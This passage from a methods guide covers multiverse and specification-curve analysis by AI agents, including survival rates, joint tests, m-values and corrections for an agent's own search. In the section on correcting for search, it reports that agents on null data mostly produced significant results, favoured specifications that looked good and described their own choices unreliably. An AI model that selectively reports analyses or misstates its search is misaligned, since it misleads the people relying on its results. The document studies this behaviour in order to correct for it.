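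The curve also made it unnecessary to settle part of an old argument. Four published critiques of the original analysis differed on how to fix it. One proposed adding a term involving the damage a storm caused, and another proposed leaving damage out. Simonsohn and colleagues found that even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant.

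A plot with thousands of dots is hard to read, so one paper plotted only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. A third of the dots therefore came from the extremes, which made up only 6% of the specifications. An agent that plots a subset like this should state clearly on the plot how the dots were chosen.

### What pooling can hide

The numerical summaries are easier to follow on a small set of results. In an invented example, a school asks an agent whether a tutoring programme raises maths scores. The agent has two outcomes. Outcome A is a test that the programme's own staff wrote, and outcome B is a national exam. The agent should have asked which one the school meant, but it treats them as interchangeable and crosses them with three outlier rules and two sets of controls. It gets 12 estimates, in points:

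| Outlier rule | Control set | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.0 | −0.2 |

Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so that anything above 1.96 is significantly positive. For *K* estimates *b*₁, … *b*ₖ with p-values *p*₁, … *p*ₖ, the simplest summaries are:

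- Range: from min *bᵢ* to max *bᵢ*.
- Median: the middle estimate in order of size, or the average of the middle two if *K* is even.
- Sign share: (number of *bᵢ* with the claimed sign) / *K*.
- Survival rate: (number of *bᵢ* with the claimed sign and *pᵢ* < 0.05) / *K*, where the p-values come from the designated inference.

Gao and Xiao use the last two in their pipeline, with the published result as the claim. Here the claim is that tutoring helps:

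| | All 12 | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.3 to 4.6 | 3.9 to 4.6 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| Median | 2.15 | 4.15 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 2.11 | 4.20 | 0.02 |
| Sign share | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Survival rate | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The tutoring programme appears to raise scores on its own test by about four points and to have no effect on national exam scores. If the agent reported only that the median effect was 2.15 points and that 75% of the estimates were positive, the school would probably conclude that tutoring brings a moderate and fairly reliable benefit, even though no estimate falls between 0.4 and 3.9 points.

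Paper D, one of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao reassessed, made claims about two outcomes. The published conclusion held in 78% of the specifications for the first outcome and 7% for the second. The pooled rate of 43% is far from the rate for either outcome.

One bad specification can also stretch the range, as the team that reported an odds ratio of 2.93 did in the football study. The range tends to grow as the agent adds specifications, so two ranges are comparable only if they come from comparable sets of specifications. An interquartile range mostly avoids both problems, but it can leave out a small group of analyses that deserve attention.

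The sign share and the survival rate can differ widely. In Paper C, 95% of the specifications had the published sign but only 3% survived, largely because the designated standard errors allowed for the level at which the treatment had been assigned. The direction of the effect seems fairly stable, but the evidence that the effect differs from zero is weak. An agent that reported only one of these figures would give the wrong impression.

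The survival rate also depends on the inference method. For Paper G, it was 17% with a bootstrap method suited to small numbers of clusters, but would have been 25% with ordinary clustered standard errors.

### Finding the fork behind the spread

To find out which fork matters, an agent can calculate the survival rate separately for each of its options. Gao and Xiao define the invalidation rate of a fork as the gap between the highest and lowest of these rates:

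invalidation rate = maxₒ *V*ₒ − minₒ *V*ₒ

Here *V*ₒ is the survival rate among specifications that use option *o*. In one of their papers, the conclusion survived in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. The invalidation rate was 56 percentage points, so accepting the conclusion requires accepting the published definition.

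Another measure is the share of variance that a fork explains:

*R*² = Σₒ *n*ₒ(*b̄*ₒ − *b̄*)² / Σᵢ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²

The number of specifications with option *o* is *n*ₒ, their mean estimate is *b̄*ₒ, and *b̄* is the mean of all the estimates. In the tutoring example, the two outcome means each lie about 2.09 points from the overall mean, so the top of the fraction is 12 × 2.09² ≈ 52.5. The bottom is 53.2. The forks compare as follows:

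| Fork | Invalidation rate | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 100 points | 98.7% |
| Control set | 0 points | 0.4% |
| Outlier rule | 0 points | 0.1% |

The remaining 0.8% comes from combinations of options. With this table, the agent can tell the school that the outlier rule and the controls hardly matter and that the choice of test decides the answer.

Either measure can mislead on its own. If no specification survives, every fork has an invalidation rate of zero, as happened with Papers E and H. A check that applies to every specification has no invalidation rate, because the agent never varied it. In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications survived, but only one of the 91 passed a placebo test.

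The share of variance has a different weakness because it does not measure how far apart the estimates are. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, the choice between logarithms and original units explained 88% of the variance in the trend of the quoted spread, but the agents' estimates of that trend barely differed, so the choice made little practical difference. The choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance in trading volume, and it mattered a great deal, because agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%.

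A fork can also change the conclusion even if it explains little of the variance. For market efficiency, the choice between the absolute and the signed value of the autocorrelation explained only 17% of the variance, but it reversed the sign of the median trend among the agents that faced it. An agent that reports a fork's share of the variance should therefore also report the median estimate for each option.

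In a full grid, which includes every combination of options equally often, the shares of variance due to each analytic choice don't overlap. In a sample of analyses they usually do, because an agent that tends to choose one measure may also tend to choose one model. The R Project documents a function, icc_specs, that takes a multilevel model with every analytic choice as a grouping variable and reports how much variance each choice, or combination of choices, accounts for.

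Miao and colleagues had the same problem with their 4,392 logged specifications on immigration and welfare. They used a regression to estimate how each option changed the odds of a positive result with the other choices held fixed. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country multiplied those odds by 0.11, while measuring it by new arrivals multiplied them by 5.3. No single choice completely separated positive from negative results, but together the choices predicted the sign very well. Given one positive and one negative specification, a model using only their descriptions, sample sizes and numbers of countries would rank the pair correctly about 92% of the time.

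### Testing the whole set at once

A reader can't tell from any of these summaries whether the results could have arisen by chance. If 37 of 1,728 specifications are significant, for example, the reader doesn't know whether that is many or few. The usual formulas don't help, because the specifications share data and are far from independent. Simonsohn and colleagues instead work out what the whole curve would look like if there were no effect.

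The test starts with a single number that describes the curve. In the published version of their method, Simonsohn and colleagues propose three such numbers: the median estimate, the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction, and the average *z*-score. (Their 2015 working paper used the share of estimates with the majority sign instead of the average *z*-score.) The agent then follows these steps:

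1. Calculate the chosen number from the real data.
2. Make a dataset in which the effect is zero but everything else stays as it was. In an experiment, shuffle the column that says who received the treatment. In an observational study, subtract the estimated effect from each person's outcome, then draw a new sample of rows with replacement.
3. Run every specification on the new dataset and calculate the same number.
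4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis* gives 1,000 repetitions as an example.
5. Find the share of these datasets whose number is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the joint p-value.

Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the hurricane names 500 times. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets, so chance could easily produce the 37 significant results found in the real data (joint p-value = 425/500 = 0.85).

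They also tested a field experiment in which researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs under names that were or weren't distinctively Black. Their 90 specifications covered two claims from that study:

| Claim | Median estimate | Estimates with predicted sign | Significant with predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 deaths (*p* = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (*p* = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (*p* = 0.850) |
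| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (*p* < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (*p* = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (*p* < 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points less (*p* = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (*p* = 0.130) | 13 of 90 (*p* = 0.162) |

None of the three numbers supports the first claim. The evidence for fewer callbacks is strong, but the evidence about better CVs is mixed. When results are mixed, an agent could easily report only the number that came out significant, so it should choose its test statistic when it fixes the designated inference.

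The test has one very useful property. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data with no effect and ran five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression wrongly found a significant effect more than 40% of the time. The joint test did so about 5% of the time, as it should, because the same faulty regressions also ran on the datasets without an effect. (Calculating each regression's own p-value by resampling fixed the problem too.)

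The shuffle is valid only if every unit could equally well have received any treatment. This is a little doubtful for the hurricanes, since forecasters began to alternate male and female names only in 1979. Shuffling names separately within the periods before and after that change would be safer.

If the joint test rejects, that is evidence only that the effect is nonzero in at least one specification. In the tutoring example, the test would probably reject because the estimates for outcome A are about four standard errors above zero, but this wouldn't show that tutoring helps with the national exam. Rejection also doesn't rule out a confounder that every specification omits.

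A joint test can also reject the null when few estimates survive individually. In Gao and Xiao's Paper A, only 30% of the distinct estimates survived individually, yet the joint test gave *p* = 0.035. Together, the specifications provided evidence of an effect, even though most were too imprecise to establish it alone.

Other researchers combine the p-values. *Global p-Values in Multi-Design Studies* (2025) proposes one way to do this and notes that earlier methods often had little power to detect real effects. Resampling methods can also adjust each specification's p-value to account for the whole search. An agent would need one of these to say which specifications show an effect.

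### The m-value

A human may already have a result, perhaps from a published paper or an earlier run, and want to know whether it is typical of what other analysts would find. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, for this purpose. It compares the result with those of other analyses that someone might have run on the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis might have found in other datasets.

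Let *t*₀ be the reported result, such as an estimate or a *z*-score, and let *T*(*A*) be the result of analysis *A* on the same data. The definition also needs Π, a probability distribution over analyses without major errors, which says how likely an analyst is to choose each one. Then

*m* = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀]}

with *A* drawn from Π. If the reported analysis was itself a random draw from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An m-value below 0.05 should therefore come up 5% of the time, and a much higher rate among many reports suggests that something other than chance determined which analyses people reported.

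Nobody can observe Π directly, so Miao and colleagues estimate it from the 4,392 specifications logged by their agents with opposing and neutral views. They call this procedure Agentic Bootstrap. To estimate the m-value, they find the share of these specifications with results at or above the reported result and the share with results at or below it, then double the smaller share.

For example, one human analysis of the immigration data had a *z*-score of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. About 1.5% of the 4,392 specifications, or roughly 66, must have given a result at least that negative. The standard error of this m-value would be about 0.004 if the specifications were independent. But they came from only 60 agent runs, and an agent's successive models tend to be similar, so Miao and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

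The middle 95% of the logged *z*-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Depending on the analysis, the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect-size estimates spanned 0.040, while the average confidence interval from a single analysis was 0.014 wide. The spread across analyses was therefore about 2.8 times as wide as the interval a reader would normally see.

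Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. They found that 13.5% of the m-values were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws, and 1.8% were below 0.01. Of the significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

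The comparison assumes that the agents' analyses represent what the humans might have done, but about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that don't appear in the agents' logs. Some of the excess in the tails could therefore come from a difference in methods rather than from selection. The logs also include every model an agent tried. Even an honest analyst might discard weak early attempts, so the reported results wouldn't be a random draw from such a list.

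More seriously, the m-value depends on who generated the analyses. Suppose an agent logs 100 analyses and one of them is at least as high as the reported result, so *m* = 0.02. Someone then adds 20 analyses from agents that strongly believe in a high result, and all 20 exceed the reported one. The count becomes 21 out of 120 and *m* rises to 0.35, even though the data and the reported analysis haven't changed.

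Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the agents, the beliefs in their prompts and the instructions. When they rebuilt the distribution with Codex agents running on GPT-5.4, the two versions agreed on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but it doesn't settle which beliefs the agents should be given, or in what proportions.

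A large m-value doesn't make a claim robust, either. A report with a *z*-score of 2.5 on the immigration question would be significant (*p* ≈ 0.01) and have an m-value above 0.05, even though 71% of the logged estimates were negative. In the tutoring example, a report of 4.2 points looks typical, with an m-value of 2 × 3/12 = 0.5, even though half of the specifications found nothing. The m-value is also very coarse with only 12 specifications. The highest estimate, 4.6, has an m-value of 2 × 1/12 ≈ 0.17, and any report above 4.6 would get 0.

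### Why a share of specifications isn't a probability

If 75% of specifications support a claim, the claim is not necessarily 75% likely to be true, for several reasons.

All the specifications use the same data, so if the stronger pupils happened to get the tutoring, all 12 estimates could be too high. Twelve studies of different pupils would be much better evidence than 12 analyses of the same ones. The CV experiment shows how strong this dependence can be. All 90 estimates had the predicted sign, which would have been almost impossible without a real effect if the estimates had been independent. Yet the joint p-value was 0.125. Simonsohn and colleagues count a shuffled dataset that exactly ties the observed result as half, and no dataset can have more than 90 matching signs, so about a quarter of the shuffled datasets must also have had 90.

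Near-duplicate specifications can distort the survival rate because each one is counted separately. Suppose the tutoring agent adds two more versions of outcome A, with slightly different rules for rounding half-marks, and the new estimates are all close to 4 again. There are now 18 specifications for outcome A and six for outcome B, so the survival rate has risen from 50% to 75% without any new evidence about tutoring. Gao and Xiao point out that their survival rate has this weakness. They checked for exact duplicates and found only 191 distinct estimates among the 216 specifications for Paper A. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but removing them wouldn't have removed the extra versions of outcome A, because their estimates are similar rather than identical.

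The example also shows that if each specification counts once, the weight of each option at a fork depends on how many variants the agent thought of, and an option it never listed gets no weight.

To get a real probability, someone has to say how plausible each analysis was to begin with. Bayesian model averaging does this explicitly. The analyst gives each model *Mₖ* a prior probability, and the data *D* then update it:

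Pr(*Mₖ* | *D*) = Pr(*D* | *Mₖ*) Pr(*Mₖ*) / Σⱼ Pr(*D* | *Mⱼ*) Pr(*Mⱼ*)

The term Pr(*D* | *Mₖ*) measures how well the model predicted the data, averaged over the parameter values that the analyst thought plausible beforehand. The probability that an effect Δ is positive is then a weighted average:

Pr(Δ > 0 | *D*) = Σₖ Pr(Δ > 0 | *Mₖ*, *D*) Pr(*Mₖ* | *D*)

Suppose one model estimates an effect of 4 and another an effect of 1, and the first predicted the data three times as well. If the analyst thought them equally plausible at the start, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the averaged estimate is 3.25. An analyst who gave the first model a prior probability of only 0.2 would get weights of about 0.43 and 0.57 and an estimate of about 2.3. The average still depends on the analyst's judgement about the prior probabilities, but readers can see those numbers and substitute their own.

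Model averaging doesn't work for every multiverse analysis, though. Comparing Pr(*D* | *Mₖ*) across models makes sense only when they predict the same data, so it can't weigh an analysis of the programme's test against one of the national exam, or an analysis that includes outliers against one that excludes them. The effect also has to mean the same thing in every model.

Even where the comparison is possible, the model that predicts best may be the wrong one for a causal question. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, fatigue was partly a result of depression, so a model that included fatigue would tend to predict depression better. Model averaging would then put most of its weight on the specifications that hid the true effect, so the agent still has to sort its analysis choices before averaging across them.

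### Correcting for an agent's own search

An agent may also search through many analyses and report only one, with an ordinary p-value. That p-value is valid for an analysis chosen in advance, but it is usually too small for one chosen because of its result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

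Their remedy relies on an agent's ability, unlike a human analyst's, to start again with no memory of what it found. The p-value needs no correction if the agent picks an analysis regardless of the data. If the agent picks that analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value is too small, and the correction depends on how much more often it does so.

The procedure has three stages. The researcher first runs the agent's finished code on many random subsamples of the data and divides them into two groups, according to whether the p-value is at or below the reported one. This part is cheap. Next, fresh copies of the agent receive subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and choose their own analyses. Each copy states its model and null hypothesis, and then judges whether they match the original ones. Finally, the researcher calculates

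corrected *p* = *pa*₁ / (*pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*a*₀)

where *a*₁ is the share of copies that chose the same analysis on favourable subsamples and *a*₀ is the share that did so on the others.

For example, suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the copies choose the same analysis 60% of the time on favourable subsamples and 30% of the time on the rest. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.291) ≈ 0.058, which is no longer significant. The selection multiplier, λ, is the corrected p-value divided by the original, here about 1.9. It equals how often the agent picks the analysis when the result is at least this favourable, divided by how often it picks it overall.

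Gunsilius and colleagues also solve one case exactly. If an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − *p*, so that analyses with smaller p-values are more likely to be reported, then 9.75% of reported p-values fall below 0.05 when the null hypothesis is true, instead of 5%. Replacing *p* with 2*p* − *p*² restores the correct rate. In their simulations with real agents, the correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%.

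The agents' accounts of their behaviour were unreliable. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. Some agents corrected for having tried several tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to correct for after looking at the data.

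The method works only if the agent chooses in much the same way on a subsample as on the full data, and chooses the same analysis often enough for the researcher to count how often it appears. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" could fail the second condition, since every copy of the agent might choose a different topic. The data must consist of independent units, which rules out time series for now. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately, and must not try different standard errors and pick among them once it has settled on a model. Running the copies can take a long time. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running its code.

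Replaying an agent also doesn't test options it never chooses. The Opus agents in Gao and Xiao's pilot all measured market efficiency with variance ratios. If one of them always reported the same variance-ratio test, whatever the data, λ would be 1 and its p-value would not change, even if every measure based on autocorrelation gave the opposite answer.

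## When the spread settles the choice

There is no point in asking a human to choose between options that all lead to the same conclusion. An agent that has run them can report the result and drop the question, as long as four conditions hold:

- All the options aim at the same estimand.
- Each option is defensible.
- The set covers the forks that an informed critic would name.
- Every result leads to the same conclusion, at the precision the decision needs.

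When these conditions hold, an agent can stop asking a human to choose among the options. The conclusion may still be false, because analyses that share a flaw will agree with one another.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Suppose a paper claims that a new rule cut trading costs in its first three months, and an agent runs every combination of its other choices with both a three-month and a three-year window. If the effect fades, half the results will be near zero and the claim will look fragile, even if the short-term effect is solid. If the effect grows, the three-year results will seem to support the claim even though they measure something else. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, the agent that rated the options marked any that changed what the estimate measured, and the count of supporting results excluded them. If an agent runs the two windows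 as separate sets and both lead to the same decision, it still doesn't need to ask a human to choose, but it should report two findings.

Including options that nobody would defend can exaggerate how much the results disagree. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications, and their results suggested that political science research lacked robustness. According to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper about plotting multiverse analyses, Auspurg criticised them for overstating the uncertainty, because many of the specifications weren't well justified and some violated the assumptions of regression.

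Analyses can also agree because they share a flaw. In Paper E, one of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao reassessed, different groups received a treatment at different times, and the original analysis included already-treated groups among the controls. The agents found that the published estimate came entirely from comparisons with those groups, and that the remaining comparisons showed an effect in the opposite direction. An agent could run dozens of variants of the original method, get much the same answer from each, and miss the problem.

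*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only the specifications justified by a causal model that someone would defend. One result still looked fragile. The second had been notoriously unstable because of specifications that none of those models justified, and the third no longer looked fragile. A reader can't tell whether a wide spread is a reason for doubt without knowing which specifications are defensible.

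A result can also look firmer than it is when the analysis omits an important choice, as when GPT-5.6 Sol left the trend control out of its analysis of Paper I. The condition mentions an informed critic because the original analyst is a poor judge of which choices matter. Across the ten papers, the choices most able to overturn a conclusion were often routine, such as the clustering level or a rule for cleaning the sample, and many of the papers barely discussed them. In five papers, the authors explicitly claimed that their results were robust, but their own data didn't support the claim.

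An agent could look for choices it missed by giving a fresh agent the question, the conclusion and a description of the data, but not its own list of analysis choices. The fresh agent would name the choices it would attack, and the first agent would check that its list included them. Ideally, the fresh agent would run on another company's model.

### How precise the agreement has to be

Whether results agree depends on what the human needs to know. Paper A estimated how a policy that began on a single date affected later behaviour, by comparing cases just before and after it. The agents varied the sample, the outcome, the length of the comparison period and how the model fitted the data on each side of the date. All 216 estimates were positive, so none of these choices changed the direction of the estimated effect.

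The size of the effect was less certain. The published analysis controlled for several variables measured after the policy began, and two of them also jumped at the start date. The validating agent ruled out that set of controls. Without that set, the median estimate was about half the published one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 42% to 85% of the published one. If the published effect were 10 units, the new median would be about 5. That difference might not matter to someone who would keep the policy for any gain, but it would matter to someone who needs a gain of at least 6 to justify the cost. The second person needs a ruling on the controls before using the estimate.

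Even the direction was slightly less certain than the 216 estimates suggest. In the grid that GPT-5.6 Sol built for the same paper, 91% of the 189 estimates were positive and none was significant.

An agent can make the precision explicit by writing down a decision threshold, τ, before it runs anything. For a question about direction, τ is zero. The agent then compares τ with the confidence interval of each specification, using the designated inference:

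- If every interval lies above τ, or every interval lies below it, all the analyses support the same decision and the agent needn't ask.
- If every interval includes τ, all the analyses are inconclusive. The human may need more data, but choosing an option won't help.
- If some intervals include τ and others don't, or if they lie on opposite sides, the conclusion depends on a fork.

The spread therefore also settles the choice when every specification fails. None of the 108 informative specifications for Paper E gave a significant result in the published direction. An agent wouldn't need to ask anyone which specification to prefer before reporting that these data don't support the published claim.

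Paper F is closer to the borderline. Its main result survived in 64 of 96 specifications (67%), including every one that used the authors' preferred functional form, the shape of the relationship that the model assumes. The result's apparent fragility therefore depends on one choice, which the authors had argued for in the paper. If their argument is sound, the agent can fix the functional form and leave the other choices open. It mustn't prefer the form because the result survives with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's grid covered only the paper's secondary analysis, so it provides no independent check on the main result.

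The other papers varied a great deal:

| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
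| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

No conclusion survived in every analysis, and only Paper A and the main analysis of Paper F kept the published sign in all of them. We can't use these figures to estimate how often published research is fragile, because the ten papers aren't a random sample. Gao and Xiao chose three while they were building the pipeline and two for their subject matter, and drew the other five at random from one year of one journal's archive. A small sample can also cause a low survival rate by making most analyses too imprecise.

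### How often 324 finance papers held up

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, by the same two researchers, covers far more papers, 324 in all. Between them, the papers reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a change in trading rules that affect some firms and not others. The agents produced 62,409 estimates.

Besides the bans on reading critiques and on estimating effects while rebuilding the data, Gao and Xiao took other precautions to stop the results from influencing the analyses. An agent chose each paper's main estimate solely by how the paper presented it. If a reproduction missed the published number, an auditor had to write down each suspected error, with evidence, before estimating how much difference it made. The auditor couldn't search for a specification that came closer to the published number. The agent that rated the options then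 fixed the grid and the inference method in writing, including the random seed, before any agent estimated an alternative.

These precautions weren't perfect. The rating agent had access to the published and reproduced estimates, though not the alternatives. The models' training data also probably included most of the papers, and perhaps some critiques of them.

A specification supported a claim if its estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Of the 306 papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, 59 had support from at least half of their specifications, and 12 from all of them. The average share of supporting specifications was 25% and the median was 15%. On average, 68% of estimates had the published sign, regardless of p-value.

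In 83 of the 306 papers (27%), no choice in the grid affected whether the claim held, so an agent would have had no reason to ask a human about any of them. But in 71 of those 83 papers, the claim held in none of the analyses, so agents should expect many unanimous results to be negative.

For the other papers, the study measured how far each choice moved the share of supporting specifications, from its least favourable option to its most favourable:

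| Choice | Papers that varied it | Average change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Details of regression-discontinuity and instrumental-variable designs | 46 | 21 points |
| Estimator | 104 | 18 points |
| Definition of the outcome | 213 | 17 points |
| Sample period and windows | 191 | 13 points |
| Control variables | 199 | 11 points |
| Functional form | 46 | 9 points |
| Outliers | 100 | 7 points |

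The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice in 21% of the papers where some choice mattered, more often than any other choice. This fits the default of asking a human how to define the outcome and running the analysis under different outlier rules, although the outlier rule can still change the result in a particular case.

In 50 papers (16%), a single choice decided the result, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and no more than 10% did under another. One of the 306 papers studied a law that states adopted on different dates. The grid used three estimators that all avoid the faulty comparisons in Paper E, but the claim held in 100% of the specifications with one estimator, 81% with another and 2% with the third.

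The study also gives a reason to distrust checks that change one choice at a time, as conventional robustness tables do. Among 114 claims that the agents had reproduced, the original paper's specification supported the claim in 81% of cases under the grid's inference method. Support fell to 64% with one choice changed, 57% with two and 47% with three or more. An agent that varies its less important choices one at a time may still find one that changes the conclusion, but finding none is weaker evidence of robustness than agreement across a full grid.

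Some of the low support probably comes from the data rather than the forks. Gao and Xiao's agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers, so they rebuilt most of the datasets from newer versions of the sources. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Support averaged 41% for the reproduced claims and 14% for the rest. Gao and Xiao ran each paper only once, with one agent rating the options. They caution that low support doesn't show that a claim is false. A real effect can lose significance under a defensible option that adds noise.

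### Agreement caused by a shared flaw

High agreement among analyses doesn't make a claim true. Paper J estimated how an action affected a later outcome by comparing cases that took the action with a weighted group of similar cases that didn't. Of the 91 specifications that survived, 90 failed the placebo test because they found an "effect" before the action, when there couldn't have been one. The two groups probably differed already, and the analyses attributed the difference to the action.

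The overall rate of 47% makes the agreement look weaker than it was. Half of the specifications used a within-unit design, which compares each case with itself over time. Only one of those 96 survived, compared with 90 of the other 96 (94%). An agent that ran only the second group would have reported nearly unanimous support. The within-unit design did much better on the check for earlier effects, and after the agents repaired the sample, its estimate was close to zero (*p* = 0.76).

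Simple arithmetic shows why a spread can't reveal this kind of error. Suppose each estimate is the sum of the true effect θ, a bias *B* that all the analyses share, and a difference *dᵢ* due to the options in specification *i*:

*bᵢ* = θ + *B* + *dᵢ*

The gap between any two estimates is then

*bᵢ* − *bⱼ* = *dᵢ* − *dⱼ*

A bias shared by every specification cancels out when the estimates are compared, so the spread doesn't show it. If the true effect is 0, the shared bias is 4, and the analysis options move the estimate by at most 0.3 in either direction, every estimate falls between 3.7 and 4.3. Running another thousand specifications with the same bias would only make the wrong answer look more reliable.

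Agreement is more informative when the analyses would fail for different reasons. The main analysis of Paper B survived in only 9% of its specifications, but a second design in the paper compared cases near the cut-off for receiving the treatment. It gave large estimates in the published direction across the range of bandwidths the authors had tried. The second design relies on different assumptions, so a flaw in the main analysis needn't affect it. Gao and Xiao based this evidence on the intervals reported in the paper, a looser standard than Gao and Xiao applied to the grid.

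### The case for trying to refute the result

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents make this problem more urgent. An agent writing software can run each version against tests and discard the ones that fail. Running another regression doesn't rule out an explanation of the data in the same way. An experiment might, but the agent usually can't run one, so it can keep producing plausible accounts of the same data without getting closer to the truth.

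In a demonstration using an American health survey from 2017–18, one agent was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another was told to find no relationship. The first reported that symptom scores, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported no relationship.

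The demonstration is weaker than it first appears. Rescaled to 10 nmol/L to match the first agent's, the second agent's estimate was an increase of 0.005 points, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results don't contradict each other. The second agent was also prompted to ignore the survey's sampling design in its main model, which many statisticians wouldn't accept. Still, someone who read only the first report would have come away with a different impression from someone who read only the second.

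Fa and Culjak propose that every claim an agent makes without an experiment should come with a serious attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run checks that the conclusion should fail if it came from confounding, biased selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it took time they could spend on another paper. An agent can run these checks as easily as the original analysis, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

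They also make a stronger claim, that an agent's findings in empirical science should count only as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They point out that POPPER, a system whose agents design a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis, still uses only existing data. This standard would rule out firm conclusions about many questions on which people have to act, since nobody can run an experiment on a law that states passed decades ago. But the weaker proposal doesn't depend on this standard. Running alternative specifications tests whether arbitrary choices produced the result, and ruling out other explanations requires different checks.

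### Checks to report beside the curve

A specification curve should therefore come with diagnostics that could have shown the whole curve to be wrong. Gao and Xiao's assessments suggest several:

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on a period before the treatment | The groups already differed | In Paper J, 90 of the 91 surviving results failed |
| Move the start date to times when nothing happened | Ordinary fluctuations look like an effect | In Paper A, 172 false dates gave a joint p-value of 0.035, though another model rejected this test |
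| Check whether the sample changes when the treatment starts | The treatment affected who is in the data | In Paper A, the agents found no such change |
| Examine the weight on each comparison case | One case drives the result | In Paper J, a single case carried nearly all the weight in the comparison group |
| Break the estimate into the comparisons behind it | Invalid comparisons drive the result | In Paper E, they accounted for the whole estimate |
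| Try a design with different assumptions | All the analyses share a bias | The second design supported Paper B, while the within-unit design undermined Paper J |

Where possible, the agent should run these checks on every specification and report both the survival rate and how many of the survivors also passed.

The agent should choose the checks before it sees the main estimates, because it might otherwise stop once it had found a few that passed. It should also report how many it ran, because even if an analysis has no flaws, five independent checks at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁵). The two controls that jumped in Paper A had p-values of 0.046 and 0.048. Those p-values alone would be weak grounds for dropping the controls, but both controls were also measured after the policy began.

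Passing the placebo test can also mislead. An imprecise analysis may find no significant effect before the treatment simply because it could hardly detect one, so the agent should report the placebo estimate and its interval as well as whether the analysis passed.

If every specification fails the same check, asking the human to pick one would be pointless. The agent should report that none of the specifications gives good evidence for the claim. It might also ask whether the human knows why the groups differed beforehand, since the answer could suggest a better comparison.

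Some flaws would pass every check in the table. For example, if a second law took effect on the same day as the policy in Paper A, the estimates could all be positive, the tests with false dates could find no effect, and the sample could stay the same. The agent would need to know about the other law, or have data from somewhere that adopted only one of the two, to tell their effects apart.

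## When the spread hides a judgement

A report on hundreds of specifications can look complete even when its conclusion depends on one choice that was never varied or is hard to find in the summary. The reader assumes the spread covers all the uncertainty, and doesn't learn that anyone had to make a judgement.

### Two questions under one name

In the pilot by Gao and Xiao, 60 of the 150 agents measured trading volume as the number of shares traded, and most of the others used their dollar value. The median result was a rise of 6.1% a year among the agents that used dollar value and a fall of 4.6% among those that counted shares.

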